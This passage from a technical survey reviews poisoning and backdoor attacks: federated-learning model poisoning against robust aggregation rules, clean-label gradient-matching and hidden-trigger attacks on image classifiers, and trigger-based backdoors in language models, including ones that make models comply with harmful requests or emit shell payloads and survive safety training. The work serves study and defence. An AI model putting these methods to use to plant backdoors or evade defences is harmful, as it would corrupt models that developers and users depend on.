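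Knowing the aggregation rule helps an attacker most when the rule has a flaw the attacker can exploit. Fang and colleagues' filter scores each update by leaving it out and checking how the result changes. If the filter is used with a trimmed mean, which already discards extreme updates, leaving out an extreme update changes almost nothing, so that update scores about as well as an honest one. An attacker who knows this can send updates of any size. On a dataset of shopping records, such an attacker reduced accuracy by 89.2 points whether or not it could see the genuine updates, while an attacker who knew neither the rule nor those updates reduced it by 8.5.

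More knowledge did not always lead to more damage. Against Bulyan, the attacker who knew only the aggregation rule removed 34.6 points, while the attacker who knew neither the rule nor the updates removed 41.1. An attacker can always ignore what it knows, so the attack tailored to Bulyan was not the best one available. Fang and colleagues' earlier attack, given both the updates and the rule, removed between 7.0 and 21.8 points in these tests. For every rule in the table, the best new attack that used neither did more damage than theirs.

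### When the clients' data differ

Seeing the genuine updates helped the attacker so little on CIFAR-10 partly because Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had divided the images among the clients at random, so the attacker's ten clients were a representative sample of all fifty. They ran the same comparison on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which each of 3,400 clients has one person's writing. The server selected 60 clients in each round.

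Seeing the genuine updates let an attacker who knew the rule remove 9.6 more points on FEMNIST, averaged over the same seven rules. Most of this difference came from Krum and Multi-Krum. Against Krum, the attacker removed 30.0 points with the updates and 2.9 without them. Against Multi-Krum, it removed 78.8 with them and 57.1 without. Krum adopts a single update, so the attacker has to place its own very precisely, and one person's handwriting probably doesn't predict well how sixty other people's data will change the model.

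Knowing the rule helped the attacker much less here. It added an average of 3.2 points for an attacker who saw the updates and subtracted 2.6 for one who did not. The CIFAR-10 finding that knowing the rule helps more than seeing the updates therefore does not hold for every federated system.

Seeing the genuine updates also helped attackers more when fewer clients took part. In another CIFAR-10 test, the server used only 10 of the 50 clients in each round. An attacker who knew the rule gained an average of 5.7 points from seeing the updates, compared with 2.3 when all 50 took part. The attacks did less damage overall, because in some rounds the server selected hardly any malicious clients.

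The attackers in these tests usually controlled 20% of the clients, a large share for a system with millions of phones. Against Krum, an attacker who knew the aggregation rule but could not see the genuine updates reduced AlexNet's accuracy to the level of random guessing with only 5% of the clients.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also designed their own rule, called divide-and-conquer. It finds the direction in which the updates differ most and removes those that lie farthest along it. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the worst attack on this rule, which they designed with full knowledge of it, reduced accuracy by 6.1 points, compared with 36.8 points for the worst attack on the best earlier rule. On FEMNIST, they claim a substantial improvement over earlier rules only against attackers who cannot see the genuine updates.

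### Backdoors that outlast the attacker

The attacks described so far lower a model's general accuracy, but a federated backdoor also has to persist through the honest updates that follow it. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an early method. The attacker trains a copy of the global model that contains the backdoor, then scales up its update so that the server's average is close to that copy. According to Zhang and colleagues, the correct scaling factor is the number of participants divided by the server's learning rate. Clients usually know neither number, but an attacker can estimate the ratio by trial and error.

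Enlarging the malicious update works best when honest updates are small, as they tend to be late in training. Norm bounding limits the size of every client's update, so the attacker can't use a larger one to outweigh the others. The attacker then needs many rounds to insert the backdoor, and honest clients can overwrite it between the rounds in which the attacker participates.

In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who controls one client at a time while the server defends with norm bounding. The attacker sees the global model when the server selects its client, and knows the number of local training steps and the learning rate. It cannot see the other clients' updates or predict when it will next be selected.

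In one experiment, the attacker simulates the next few rounds of training before sending an update. It uses its own clean data to imitate other clients' training, and chooses the update that keeps the backdoor working throughout the simulation. The baseline attacker, based on Bagdasaryan and colleagues' method, optimizes its update for the current round only. Both attackers have the same information, so the comparison measures what an attacker gains by forecasting other clients' behaviour.

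The tests covered attackers who took part in every round for a limited period and attackers whom the server selected at random. When selection was random, the attacker took part 50 or 100 times during the first 500 of 2,000 rounds. The table shows the backdoor's average success rate after the attacker last took part.

| Task | Every round, baseline | Every round, with forecast | Random rounds, baseline | Random rounds, with forecast |
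|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uneven data | 63.7% | 68.0% | 47.6% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10, even data | 71.0% | 77.8% | 59.4% | 80.6% |
| Next-word prediction, Reddit | 11.3% | 27.8% | 11.0% | 31.3% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 27.9% | 36.9% | 26.9% | 29.9% |

Forecasting helped the attacker in every case. On three of the four tasks, it helped more when the attacker's turns came at random, which is when other clients have the most opportunity to undo the attack. In one CIFAR-10 run, 100 of about 20,000 contributions were malicious. The forecasting attacker's backdoor still worked 60% of the time at the end of training, 1,500 rounds after the attack period, compared with 20% for the baseline.

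Of the settings that Wen and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, forecasting 11 steps ahead planted the backdoor fastest, but forecasting 9 steps ahead gave the highest final success rate. All the random turns came in the first quarter of training, so these tests do not show whether an attacker would do better to wait.

Another way to make a backdoor last is to change only parameters that honest clients' updates hardly touch. Neurotoxin, an attack from 2022, finds these parameters using the combined update from the previous round. An attacker whom the server selects at random usually doesn't have that update, so Wen and colleagues had Neurotoxin estimate which parameters to change from the attacker's own data. Its backdoor lasted longer than the baseline's but took hold slowly, and overall it did worse than the forecasting attack. It might have done better with the combined update.

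The forecasting attack's success depends on the aggregation rule. Wen and colleagues designed it for norm bounding, which they describe as widely used in industrial systems, and found that Krum, Multi-Krum and the median can stop it.

### Keeping the same direction for many rounds

An attacker can also use successive global models to plan a longer attack on overall accuracy. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, argue that earlier attacks were weak because their effects cancelled out across rounds. In an experiment on handwritten digits with trimmed-mean aggregation, they measured how often the malicious updates reversed direction from one round to the next. When Fang and colleagues' attack had access to every genuine update, its updates reversed direction on about 10% of the parameters per round for roughly the first 1,000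 rounds, and the model's error rate was high. Later they reversed on more than 40% per round, close to the 50% expected from random directions, and the model recovered.

This attack recalculates its direction every round to oppose the honest clients' updates. When those updates change direction, the attack does too, which undoes some of its earlier effect. An attacker who sees each round perfectly can therefore achieve little over the whole run.

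In PoisonedFL, an attack by Xie and colleagues, the attacker chooses a random direction for every parameter before training and keeps it throughout. The attack is static in this respect and adapts only the size of its updates, based on the global models that the server sends to every selected client. The attacker subtracts one global model from the next to get the combined update, then subtracts its own contribution, scaled to the same length as that update. The remainder is a rough estimate of the size of a normal change to each parameter.

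The attacker also uses the global models to check whether the server is accepting its updates. It counts how many parameters have moved in its chosen direction over the last 50 rounds. If the server had discarded all its updates, about half would have moved that way by chance. In a model with a million parameters that move independently, the expected count would be about 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500, so a count of 501,200 would be enough to reject chance at the 1% level. If the count is too low, the attacker sends smaller updates. CHAMP, a 2025 attack, also became more successful by inferring whether the server had accepted its contributions.

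Xie and colleagues simulated 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, with a tenth of the clients taking part in each round. They compared PoisonedFL with seven other attacks. Five of these saw every genuine update, and two of the five also knew the aggregation rule. The other two had neither kind of information. MPAF, the stronger of these two earlier attacks, pushes the global model towards a fixed random model. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 90%. The newer defences are FLTrust, which weights each update by how well it agrees with an update that the server computes from its own clean data, and FLAME, which groups updates by direction, shrinks the large ones and adds noise.

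| Defence | No attack | Best attack that saw all genuine updates | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 34.8% | 45.0% | 34.8% | 90.0% |
| Median | 34.5% | 54.6% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 34.7% | 53.5% | 67.7% | 90.0% |
| Norm bounding | 35.0% | 62.9% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| FLTrust | 34.8% | 46.5% | 34.0% | 88.8% |
| FLAME | 37.5% | 43.3% | 37.0% | 80.1% |

PoisonedFL did more damage than every other attack in 32 of 40 combinations of dataset and defence. In six more, both it and at least one other attack reduced the model to random guessing or worse. Another attack did more damage in the remaining two. In one of these, which used a dataset of shopping records and a trimmed-mean defence, Fang and colleagues' attack produced an error rate of 70%, compared with 54% for PoisonedFL.

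Seeing the genuine updates could still help an attacker, who could run PoisonedFL and would presumably estimate the size of normal updates more accurately. The comparison does not include such an attacker. It does show that robust rules can fail against someone who sees only what every selected client receives, at least when a sixth of all clients are malicious. A fixed direction may make the fake clients easier to find from their update history. Xie and colleagues tried a defence based on that history, then evaded it by reversing a small random part of the direction in each round, which weakened the attack only slightly.

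### Attacks and defences since 2025

Researchers have usually tested each new attack or defence against a different selection of existing methods, which makes their results hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark tests every pairing of 15 attacks and 17 defences on two datasets, with two training algorithms and with data distributed both evenly and unevenly among clients, for a total of 2,040 combinations. All clients take part in every round.

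The most effective attacks on general accuracy differed between the datasets. On handwritten digits, the three most effective were "Little is Enough", the reversal of the average genuine update, and one of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attacks that do not use the server's rule. All three use statistics of the genuine updates. On CIFAR-10, the most effective were Fang and colleagues' attack and two simple ones, one in which clients send random noise and one in which they reverse the sign of their own update. These two need no information about other clients or the server's rule.

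This seems to contradict Fang and colleagues, who found that a random attack had little effect in most of their tests. But they drew the attack's values from the distribution of honest ones, so it resembled an ordinary update. The noise in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark has no such restriction and does more damage as its variance rises. The benchmark also includes defences that do not filter out extreme updates, and noise can do a lot of harm there even if the attacker has no inside information. Zhang and colleagues say that Krum, Multi-Krum and the median can handle these simple attacks effectively.

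The other recent change concerns what malicious clients can learn from one another. Most earlier experiments let them pool their data and agree on a common update in each round. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) consider this unrealistic because an attacker who needs 20% of a million devices would have to keep 200,000 of them in contact undetected. They also doubt that fake clients, like those in PoisonedFL, would get past a server that verifies its clients.

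In XFED, an attack by Mouri and colleagues, each compromised device works alone, with its own data and the global models it has received. It uses the sequence of models to set the size of its malicious update. Mouri and colleagues report that, in tests on six datasets, XFED got past eight defences and did more damage than six earlier attacks. If this holds up, an attacker can also do without information shared between compromised devices. The devices are still coordinated to some degree, because they all run the same malicious program. The attacker distributes this program before training, so the devices don't need to communicate later, as with PoisonedFL's fixed direction.

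Some defences also give the server more information. Zhang and colleagues describe centred clipping, which uses the previous round's combined update as a reference point and limits how much each new update can differ from it. It is meant for attacks that build up over several rounds, but an attack that always pushes in the same direction might gradually shift the reference point as well. Xie and colleagues did not include centred clipping among their eight defences.

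A server can also keep a small set of clean data and compare the clients' updates with one it computes from that data, as FLTrust does. Mouri and colleagues acknowledge that such data can help against model poisoning, but object that a federated server is not supposed to hold any client data. The defense is also unreliable, since PoisonedFL raised the error rate under FLTrust to at least 67% on all five datasets.

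## Experiments with attackers who see nothing of training

An attacker who posts poisoned pictures or text on the web and waits for a company to collect them sees nothing of the training. This attacker is static and has to finish the poison before the victim picks the model's starting parameters. In federated learning, by contrast, even a compromised device working alone receives the global model in the rounds it joins.

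An attacker who can't observe the victim's training can simulate it with a surrogate model. Attacks that use only correctly labelled images depend on this simulation, and many fail when the victim's model is trained differently from the surrogate. Attackers don't need to simulate training if the poisoned examples can openly demonstrate the behaviour they want, as in recent backdoor attacks on language models.

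### Matching a gradient on a surrogate model

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) studies an attacker who wants a model to misclassify one specific picture. In the paper's example, a security system sorts images of luggage, and the attacker wants it to label a certain bag as safe. The attacker may alter a small share of the training images, usually less than 1%, and only so slightly that their labels remain correct. The attacker doesn't alter the picture of the bag, so there is no trigger.

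Ideally, the attacker would find the alterations Δ that minimise

L( f(xₜ; θ(Δ)), y_false )

where xₜ is the target picture, y_false is the label the attacker wants, and θ(Δ) is the set of parameters the victim ends up with after training on the altered data. To improve Δ directly, the attacker would have to differentiate through every step of a full training run, which is impractical for a deep network.

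Geiping and colleagues' shortcut starts from what the attacker would do if false labels were allowed. It would insert the target picture itself, labelled "safe", and the gradient from that example would push the model towards the mistake. An attacker who has to keep labels correct can imitate this gradient instead. It takes a surrogate trained on clean data, keeps the surrogate's parameters fixed, and alters the chosen images to minimise

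B = 1 − (gₜ · gₚ) / (‖gₜ‖ · ‖gₚ‖)

Here gₜ is the gradient of the loss on the falsely labelled target, and gₚ is the sum of the gradients on the altered images with their correct labels. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between gₜ and gₚ, so B is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the model had only two parameters and gₜ were (3, 4). If the unaltered images give a total gradient of (4, −3), the two gradients are at right angles, B is 1, and a training step on these images does not help the attacker. If small changes to the pixels turn the total into (4, 3), the product gₜ · gₚ is 3·4 + 4·3 = 24, both lengths are 5, and B falls to 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on the altered images moves the parameters by (−0.04, −0.03). This lowers the loss on the falsely labelled target by about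 3·0.04 + 4·0.03 = 0.24, nearly as much as the 0.25 from training on the target itself.

The objective ignores the gradients' lengths because these vary greatly during training and the attacker can't match them all. When Geiping and colleagues minimised the distance between the gradients instead, the attack's success rate against ResNet-18 fell from 91% to 61%, although minimising distance worked better on very narrow networks.

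If the victim's gradient keeps a positive cosine with the gradient of the attacker's loss at every step, and the steps are small enough, ordinary training provably lowers the attacker's loss steadily. The attacker can arrange this alignment only at the surrogate's parameters, and the victim will pass through many others. In a poisoned ResNet-18, the average cosine stayed positive throughout training, whereas in a clean one it turned negative after the early phase.

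On CIFAR-10, the attack altered 1% of the images by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, and newly initialised networks gave the target the chosen label in 90% of tests. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, the attack altered 0.05% of the images by at most 8 levels and succeeded against ResNet-18 80% of the time. For ImageNet, the attacker used a publicly available network as the surrogate and so did not have to train one.

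These attackers see nothing of the victim's run, but they usually know the clean dataset and the architecture. Knowing all the data doesn't seem essential. In one ImageNet test, Geiping and colleagues trained the surrogate on a random half of the data and the victim on a different random half, which contained only some of the poison. The attack still succeeded in four of five runs, though that is a small sample.

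### Simulating more than one moment

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) found in *MetaPoison* that poisoned images prepared on a single surrogate overfitted to that network at that stage of training and failed to cause the intended misclassification in newly initialised networks. Their attack therefore uses 24 surrogates at different stages of training. For each one, it simulates two training steps on the poisoned data and measures the loss for classifying the target as the attacker's chosen class. It then adjusts the images to lower the average loss across the surrogates. The surrogates train a little further, and any that reach the final stage restart from new random parameters. With 1% of the training data poisoned, MetaPoison succeeded in 40% to 90% of attempts across several architectures and pairs of classes. According to Huang and colleagues, no earlier attack using correctly labelled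 poison had worked on deep networks trained from scratch.

Attackers can also succeed without simulating many stages of training. Gradient matching with one fixed surrogate model succeeded against ResNet-18 in 90% of tests, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. Geiping and colleagues used it to poison ImageNet in less than four hours on a graphics processor, and estimated that MetaPoison would take more than 500 days.

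The attacker did have to simulate the victim's random cropping and flipping of images during training. The attack always succeeded when neither side cropped or flipped images. When only the victim did, success fell to 32.5%, so a static attacker who guesses one routine setting wrong can lose most of the attack's effect. Success recovered to 91% when the attacker also included random crops and flips in its preparation.

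Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, extend gradient matching to a backdoor whose trigger, a small coloured patch, never appears in the training data. The poison has to change the model's answer for a whole class of pictures once someone adds the patch to them. A surrogate trained on clean data approximates the victim's model poorly, because training on the poison changes that model. Souri and colleagues therefore retrain the surrogate on the current version of the poison four times during preparation. This raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 63% to 85%. On ImageNet, retraining twice raised it from 22% to 44%. Retraining lets a blind attacker estimate changes in the victim's model that an adaptive attacker could observe. The selection of images to alter was also important, as success on CIFAR-10 was 59% with retraining but random selection.

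### When the simulation is wrong

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) built a common benchmark in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* because researchers had tested attacks under inconsistent and often unrealistic conditions. They found that poisoning and backdoor attacks are highly sensitive to the test setup, and that existing methods may not generalise to realistic settings.

The next table gives success rates from the benchmark's test of networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The attacker may alter 1% of the images by at most 8 levels, and each rate is averaged over 100 trials. Geiping and colleagues added the results for their own attack.

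| Attack and surrogate | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier attacks | 0% | 1–4% | 1–3% |
| Gradient matching, one ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Gradient matching, four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Gradient matching, two networks of each type | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Against a victim using VGG11, adding more copies of the wrong architecture did not help, but using a mixture that included VGG11 did. An attacker who can't find out which architecture the victim uses can therefore cover several possibilities with a mixture. The hidden-trigger attack of Souri and colleagues shows how much including the right architecture helps.

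| Surrogate for the hidden-trigger attack | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture as the victim, retrained | 85.3% | 72.9% | 75.2% |
| One ResNet-18, retrained | – | 29.1% | 32.0% |
| Mixture without the victim's architecture | 63.1% | 42.4% | 55.3% |
| Mixture with the victim's architecture | 68.5% | 67.3% | 85.4% |

The attackers who used mixtures did not retrain their surrogates during preparation, so the rows differ in more than architecture. Huang and colleagues also found that poison transferred well from ResNet20 to VGG13 but much less well in the other direction.

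Researchers have tested poisoning on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service they did not control. Customers upload data and get a trained model, but never learn its architecture or settings. Huang and colleagues' MetaPoison attack succeeded in more than 15% of attempts when they poisoned 0.5% of CIFAR-10. Geiping and colleagues changed pixel values in 0.1% of ImageNet's images by up to 32 levels, uploaded the dataset, and had the service train five models. One model gave the target image the attacker's label, and all five ranked that label among their top five guesses.

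The four earlier attacks did so badly partly because most were designed for victims who fine-tune an existing model. "Feature collision" attacks alter a training image until the network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of the target. This requires the attacker to know the network, and the network's representations to hardly change during later training. In tests by Geiping and colleagues against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, two such attacks succeeded 1.25% and 3.75% of the time.

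MetaPoison, too, needed less poison when the victim fine-tuned a network whose parameters the attacker knew. About 25 altered images out of 50,000 achieved a 100% success rate, whereas 500 achieved 40% to 90% when the victim trained from scratch. Part of this difference probably comes from fine-tuning itself, which changes the parameters less than training from scratch does and so leaves the attacker less to predict.

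Defenders can also change the training process deliberately. Differentially private training clips each gradient and adds random noise to it, which limits the influence of individual examples. To reduce gradient matching's success rate below 15%, Geiping and colleagues had to add so much noise that ordinary accuracy fell by more than 20 points. Souri and colleagues used the same defense to reduce their hidden-trigger attack's success rate to 13%, but accuracy fell from 92% to 70%. An attacker who knows the noise level can add similar noise while preparing the poison, which Geiping and colleagues found effective. Souri and colleagues also tested blending pairs of training images, which lowered accuracy by about one point but reduced the attack's success rate only from 85% to 70%.

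*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) applies adversarial training to data poisoning. The learner generates attacks on its own model and trains on them to make the model less sensitive to such attacks. The defender has an advantage because it can use the model's actual parameters at each stage, while an attacker who can't see training has to rely on a surrogate model.

### Poisoning a language model without a surrogate

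Souly and colleagues attack language models without any of this preparation. Their poisoned documents contain ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random gibberish, and are meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger but behave normally otherwise. The team trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 such documents scattered at random through the data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines whether text planted on web pages would survive the crawling and filtering that come before training.

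Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. They judged success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the generated text is. A rise of 50 already meant noticeable gibberish, and models trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents ended with a rise above 200.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens in the smallest model's standard training run and 0.00016% of the 260 billion in the largest model's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents. Training the two smaller models on half or double the usual amount of data also had little effect on that number.

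Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface to switch to German after a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to push the success rate past 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A formula they fitted to the results implies that a hundredfold increase in the dataset adds only about five examples to the number needed, although they warn that other formulas could fit as well. Raising the learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16 had a larger effect, cutting the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. An attacker would therefore gain more from knowing the learning rate than the size of the dataset.

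### When the poison arrives

An attacker who plants documents on the web cannot choose when they will come up in training. To test whether the timing matters, Souly and colleagues used three checkpoints of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters. The checkpoints came from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and almost the end. They trained each on batches that contained only poisoned data. With the learning rate held constant, all three learned within four batches to switch from English to German after the trigger. With Pythia's original learning rates, they needed roughly the same number of batches, but the results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

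Another test varied the share of poison in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often those batches appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step). For a given share, success depended on the total number of poisoned examples, however much clean data came between them. Attacks with denser batches needed more poisoned examples in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on the poison, so packing more of it into one step wastes some. An attacker whose documents end up scattered at random would avoid this problem without planning to.

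Timing mattered more in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Evenly spread poison worked best. Poison at the start had mostly lost its effect by the end of training, while poison at the end worked with at least about 100 examples. But when the learning rate declined during the run, poison at the end also failed, because the last steps were too small. Wang and Chaudhuri's attackers, who knew the order of the stream, chose their positions according to the learning rate schedule. A blind attacker still gets a fairly good position when the data is randomly shuffled, because shuffling spreads the poison roughly evenly.

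### Replications and challenges in 2026

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) finds a limit to the constant-number rule when poisoned fine-tuning data is diluted. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to answer "Michael" in German from 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. In another, with batches of 128 examples and 500 of them poisoned across the whole dataset, adding clean data weakened the effect once the dataset exceeded 64,000 examples, the size above which batches average fewer than one poisoned example. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest rate each run reached stayed between 42% and 62% for every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples. Batches then averaged only 0.48 poisoned examples, so falling below one per batch doesn't by itself explain why the effect of 500 weakened. The constant-number rule may hold only when the number of poisoned examples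 is comfortably above the minimum.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) derives scaling exponents that depend on the regime, and tests language models with gibberish and with text that switches language. One of its measures compares the perplexity of poisoned and clean models on clean text as the poisoned share of the data varies. The theory does not directly contradict Souly and colleagues, because their rule concerns how many documents a backdoor needs, but it suggests that the rule may not carry over to attacks that make a model worse in general.

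### Surviving later training

Before releasing a pretrained language model, companies fine-tune it on example answers and train it with methods that reward preferred behaviour. This later training may remove a backdoor, and an attacker who sees nothing of training has no chance to repair it.

Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor only slowly. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they tested too few mixtures to determine the relationship. In fine-tuning, enough clean examples removed the Llama backdoor almost completely.

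They also simulated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. This test favours the defender, because the examples directly countered the behaviour the attacker had planted. A developer who did not know what to look for might not include such examples.

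Earlier results are mixed. According to Souly and colleagues, *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish survived later training, while those that make it comply with harmful requests mostly did not. The attacker in that paper controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data, a far larger share than 250 documents would be.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) follows a backdoor through a longer sequence of training stages, again with 0.1% poison. The poison is meant to make the model emit a payload in response to a trigger, including in tasks that ask for shell commands. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded, averaged over three training runs, when the trigger was a rare string at a random position and the poison was "declaration-based".

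| Model size | After pretraining | After training on example answers | After training on preferences | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 3.1% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 4.8% |

In the larger model, the backdoor was more active after the later stages than before them. This may be because a model has to learn the task before it can misuse it. Success rates after training on example answers were low and varied widely between runs, from 0.6% to 13.7%, but even a low rate might be useful to an attacker if a model handles many requests. In one evaluation with clean prompts, the payload never appeared after any of the later stages. On trigger-free versions of the rare-string prompts, models with this type of poison produced the payload in at most 0.06% of samples, so ordinary testing would probably have missed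 the backdoor.

### Why some blind attacks need so little information

An attacker who puts both the trigger and the unwanted response in a document does not need to predict a gradient. Whatever the parameters are when the document comes up, the victim's training program computes the step that makes the response more likely after the trigger. Clean documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so few of them counteract this step. An attack on ordinary inputs usually has to compete with clean examples of the same kind. If it also has to keep labels correct, the attacker must work out which changes will move the model in the intended direction, which depends on the parameters.

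The hidden-trigger attack fits this explanation. It also plants a backdoor, but its poison contains neither the trigger nor a false label, so the attacker has to simulate the victim. With a ResNet-18 surrogate, its success rate against the other two architectures was less than half the rate with a matching surrogate. A trigger therefore reduces what the attacker needs to know only if the poison can include both the trigger and the response.

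Geiping and colleagues also found that changing a model's answers to several ordinary inputs is harder than changing its answer to one. With 1% poison, gradient matching succeeded for 90% of targets when there was one, 65% when there were two and 36% when there were four. Increasing the poison in proportion to the number of targets did not restore the 90% rate. The success rate was 65% for four targets with 4% poison and 31% for six targets with 6% poison. These tests did not vary what the attacker could see.

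Liu and Ditzler's falsely labelled examples did great damage without a trigger or any knowledge of the parameters. The learner was no longer receiving much correct data for the task under attack, so there was little to counteract the poison. A lack of correct examples therefore seems to matter more than a trigger.

The explanation is incomplete. Clean data without the trigger can still erase a backdoor, because training on it changes parameters that the backdoor also uses. An attacker who could see the model might therefore make a backdoor last longer, as Wen and colleagues' forecasting attacker did in federated learning. Such an attacker might also need fewer than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues did not test either possibility, because they did not compare their blind attacker with one who could read the checkpoints.

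## Evidence from deployed systems

Researchers decide what the attacker can see in a simulation, but someone attacking a deployed system has to obtain that information, and some kinds are much harder to get than others. An attacker who wants to read a phone keyboard's model while it trains has to break into phones. But anyone can look up which web addresses a public dataset lists, or when Wikipedia will make its next snapshot.

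Much of the evidence about deployed systems is indirect. Researchers have simulated federated learning under realistic conditions and measured how much of a web dataset an outsider could have corrupted.

### Which attackers a federated learning company faces

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) examines which attackers matter for federated learning in production. Two of its four authors work at Google, which uses the method to train its Gboard keyboard. The paper covers attacks on a model's general accuracy and leaves out backdoors. It classifies attackers by whether they corrupt data or updates, whether they see the current model, and whether they are static or adaptive. It treats two of the eight resulting combinations as relevant to production.

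| Corrupts | Sees the model | Timing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | No | Static | Realistic |
| Data | No | Adaptive | Excluded, because the attacker has nothing to adapt to |
| Data | Yes | Static or adaptive | Excluded, because an attacker with this access would corrupt updates instead |
| Updates | No | Static or adaptive | Impossible, because the access needed to corrupt updates also reveals the model |
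| Updates | Yes | Static | Excluded, because an attacker with this access would adapt |
| Updates | Yes | Adaptive | Realistic |

The argument depends on how much access to a phone each attack requires. A data poisoner only has to give the app false data, but an attacker who wants to see the model or change an update has to break into the device. Even then, the attacker sees the model only in rounds when the server selects one of the attacker's devices. The keyboard's suggestions don't reveal the model in training, because they come from a separate model. The newly trained model presumably replaces the old one at some point, so a patient data poisoner might get some late feedback, which the argument doesn't account for.

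Some of the exclusions concern what an attacker would choose to do rather than what it could do. The excluded attackers include the data poisoner in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments, who reads the parameters at every step.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also limit the share of clients each attacker controls, to 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. These limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from counts of compromised phones. Gboard has roughly one billion installations, so the limits amount to a million phones for data poisoning and 100,000 for model poisoning. Earlier attacks that assumed control of 25% of clients would have needed 250 million phones.

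Buying 100,000 phones at the paper's price of about $25 each would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also need engineers to take over the training software and keep up with changes to it. Someone with that much control over people's phones could make money more directly through bank fraud or stolen passwords. An insider at the app's developer might reach more than 10% of the clients, but could probably control the server too.

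### Damage under realistic conditions

Companies' federated data are private, so Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated production systems with public datasets. They divided FEMNIST's handwritten characters among 34,000 clients, CIFAR-10 among 1,000 and the Purchase shopping records among 5,000. The server selected 25 or 50 clients per round and averaged their updates without any defence. The table shows the model's accuracy.

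| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients poison data | 0.01% of clients poison updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction. Its results section reverses the order of the two attackers for FEMNIST, with a loss of about 5 percentage points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning.

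According to the figures in the introduction, the attacker who could see the model did more damage than the data poisoner with a tenth as many clients. That attacker could also send any update it liked and change its attack during training, so the gap can't be attributed to visibility alone. The data poisoner had to use the phone's own training program and prepare everything in advance. Both attackers knew the server's aggregation rule. Isolating the effect of visibility would have required a data poisoner who could read the model, but the researchers had excluded that combination as unrealistic.

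Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in production, because most rounds include no malicious client. In the FEMNIST test, the server collected 50 updates in each of 500 rounds, or 25,000 in total. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, they send only two or three of these.

The conclusion also depends on how the paper measures damage, which is by comparing the highest accuracy the model reaches at any point in training with and without the attack. Under plain averaging, one enormous update is enough to ruin the model, but if that happens in round 400, the measure still counts the accuracy reached in round 399. An operator who saves and tests checkpoints could go back to the earlier version, but one who simply releases the final model might release the ruined version.

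Including more clients in each round would help the model poisoner, as Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge. With 50 clients per round, the chance that a round includes a malicious one is about 0.5%, so the first malicious update arrives after 200 rounds on average. With 5,000 clients per round, the upper end of Avent and colleagues' range, the chance is about 39%, and the attacker would probably ruin the model within the first few rounds. Plain averaging is therefore a poor defence against model poisoning in a large system, even at the percentages of malicious clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues call realistic.

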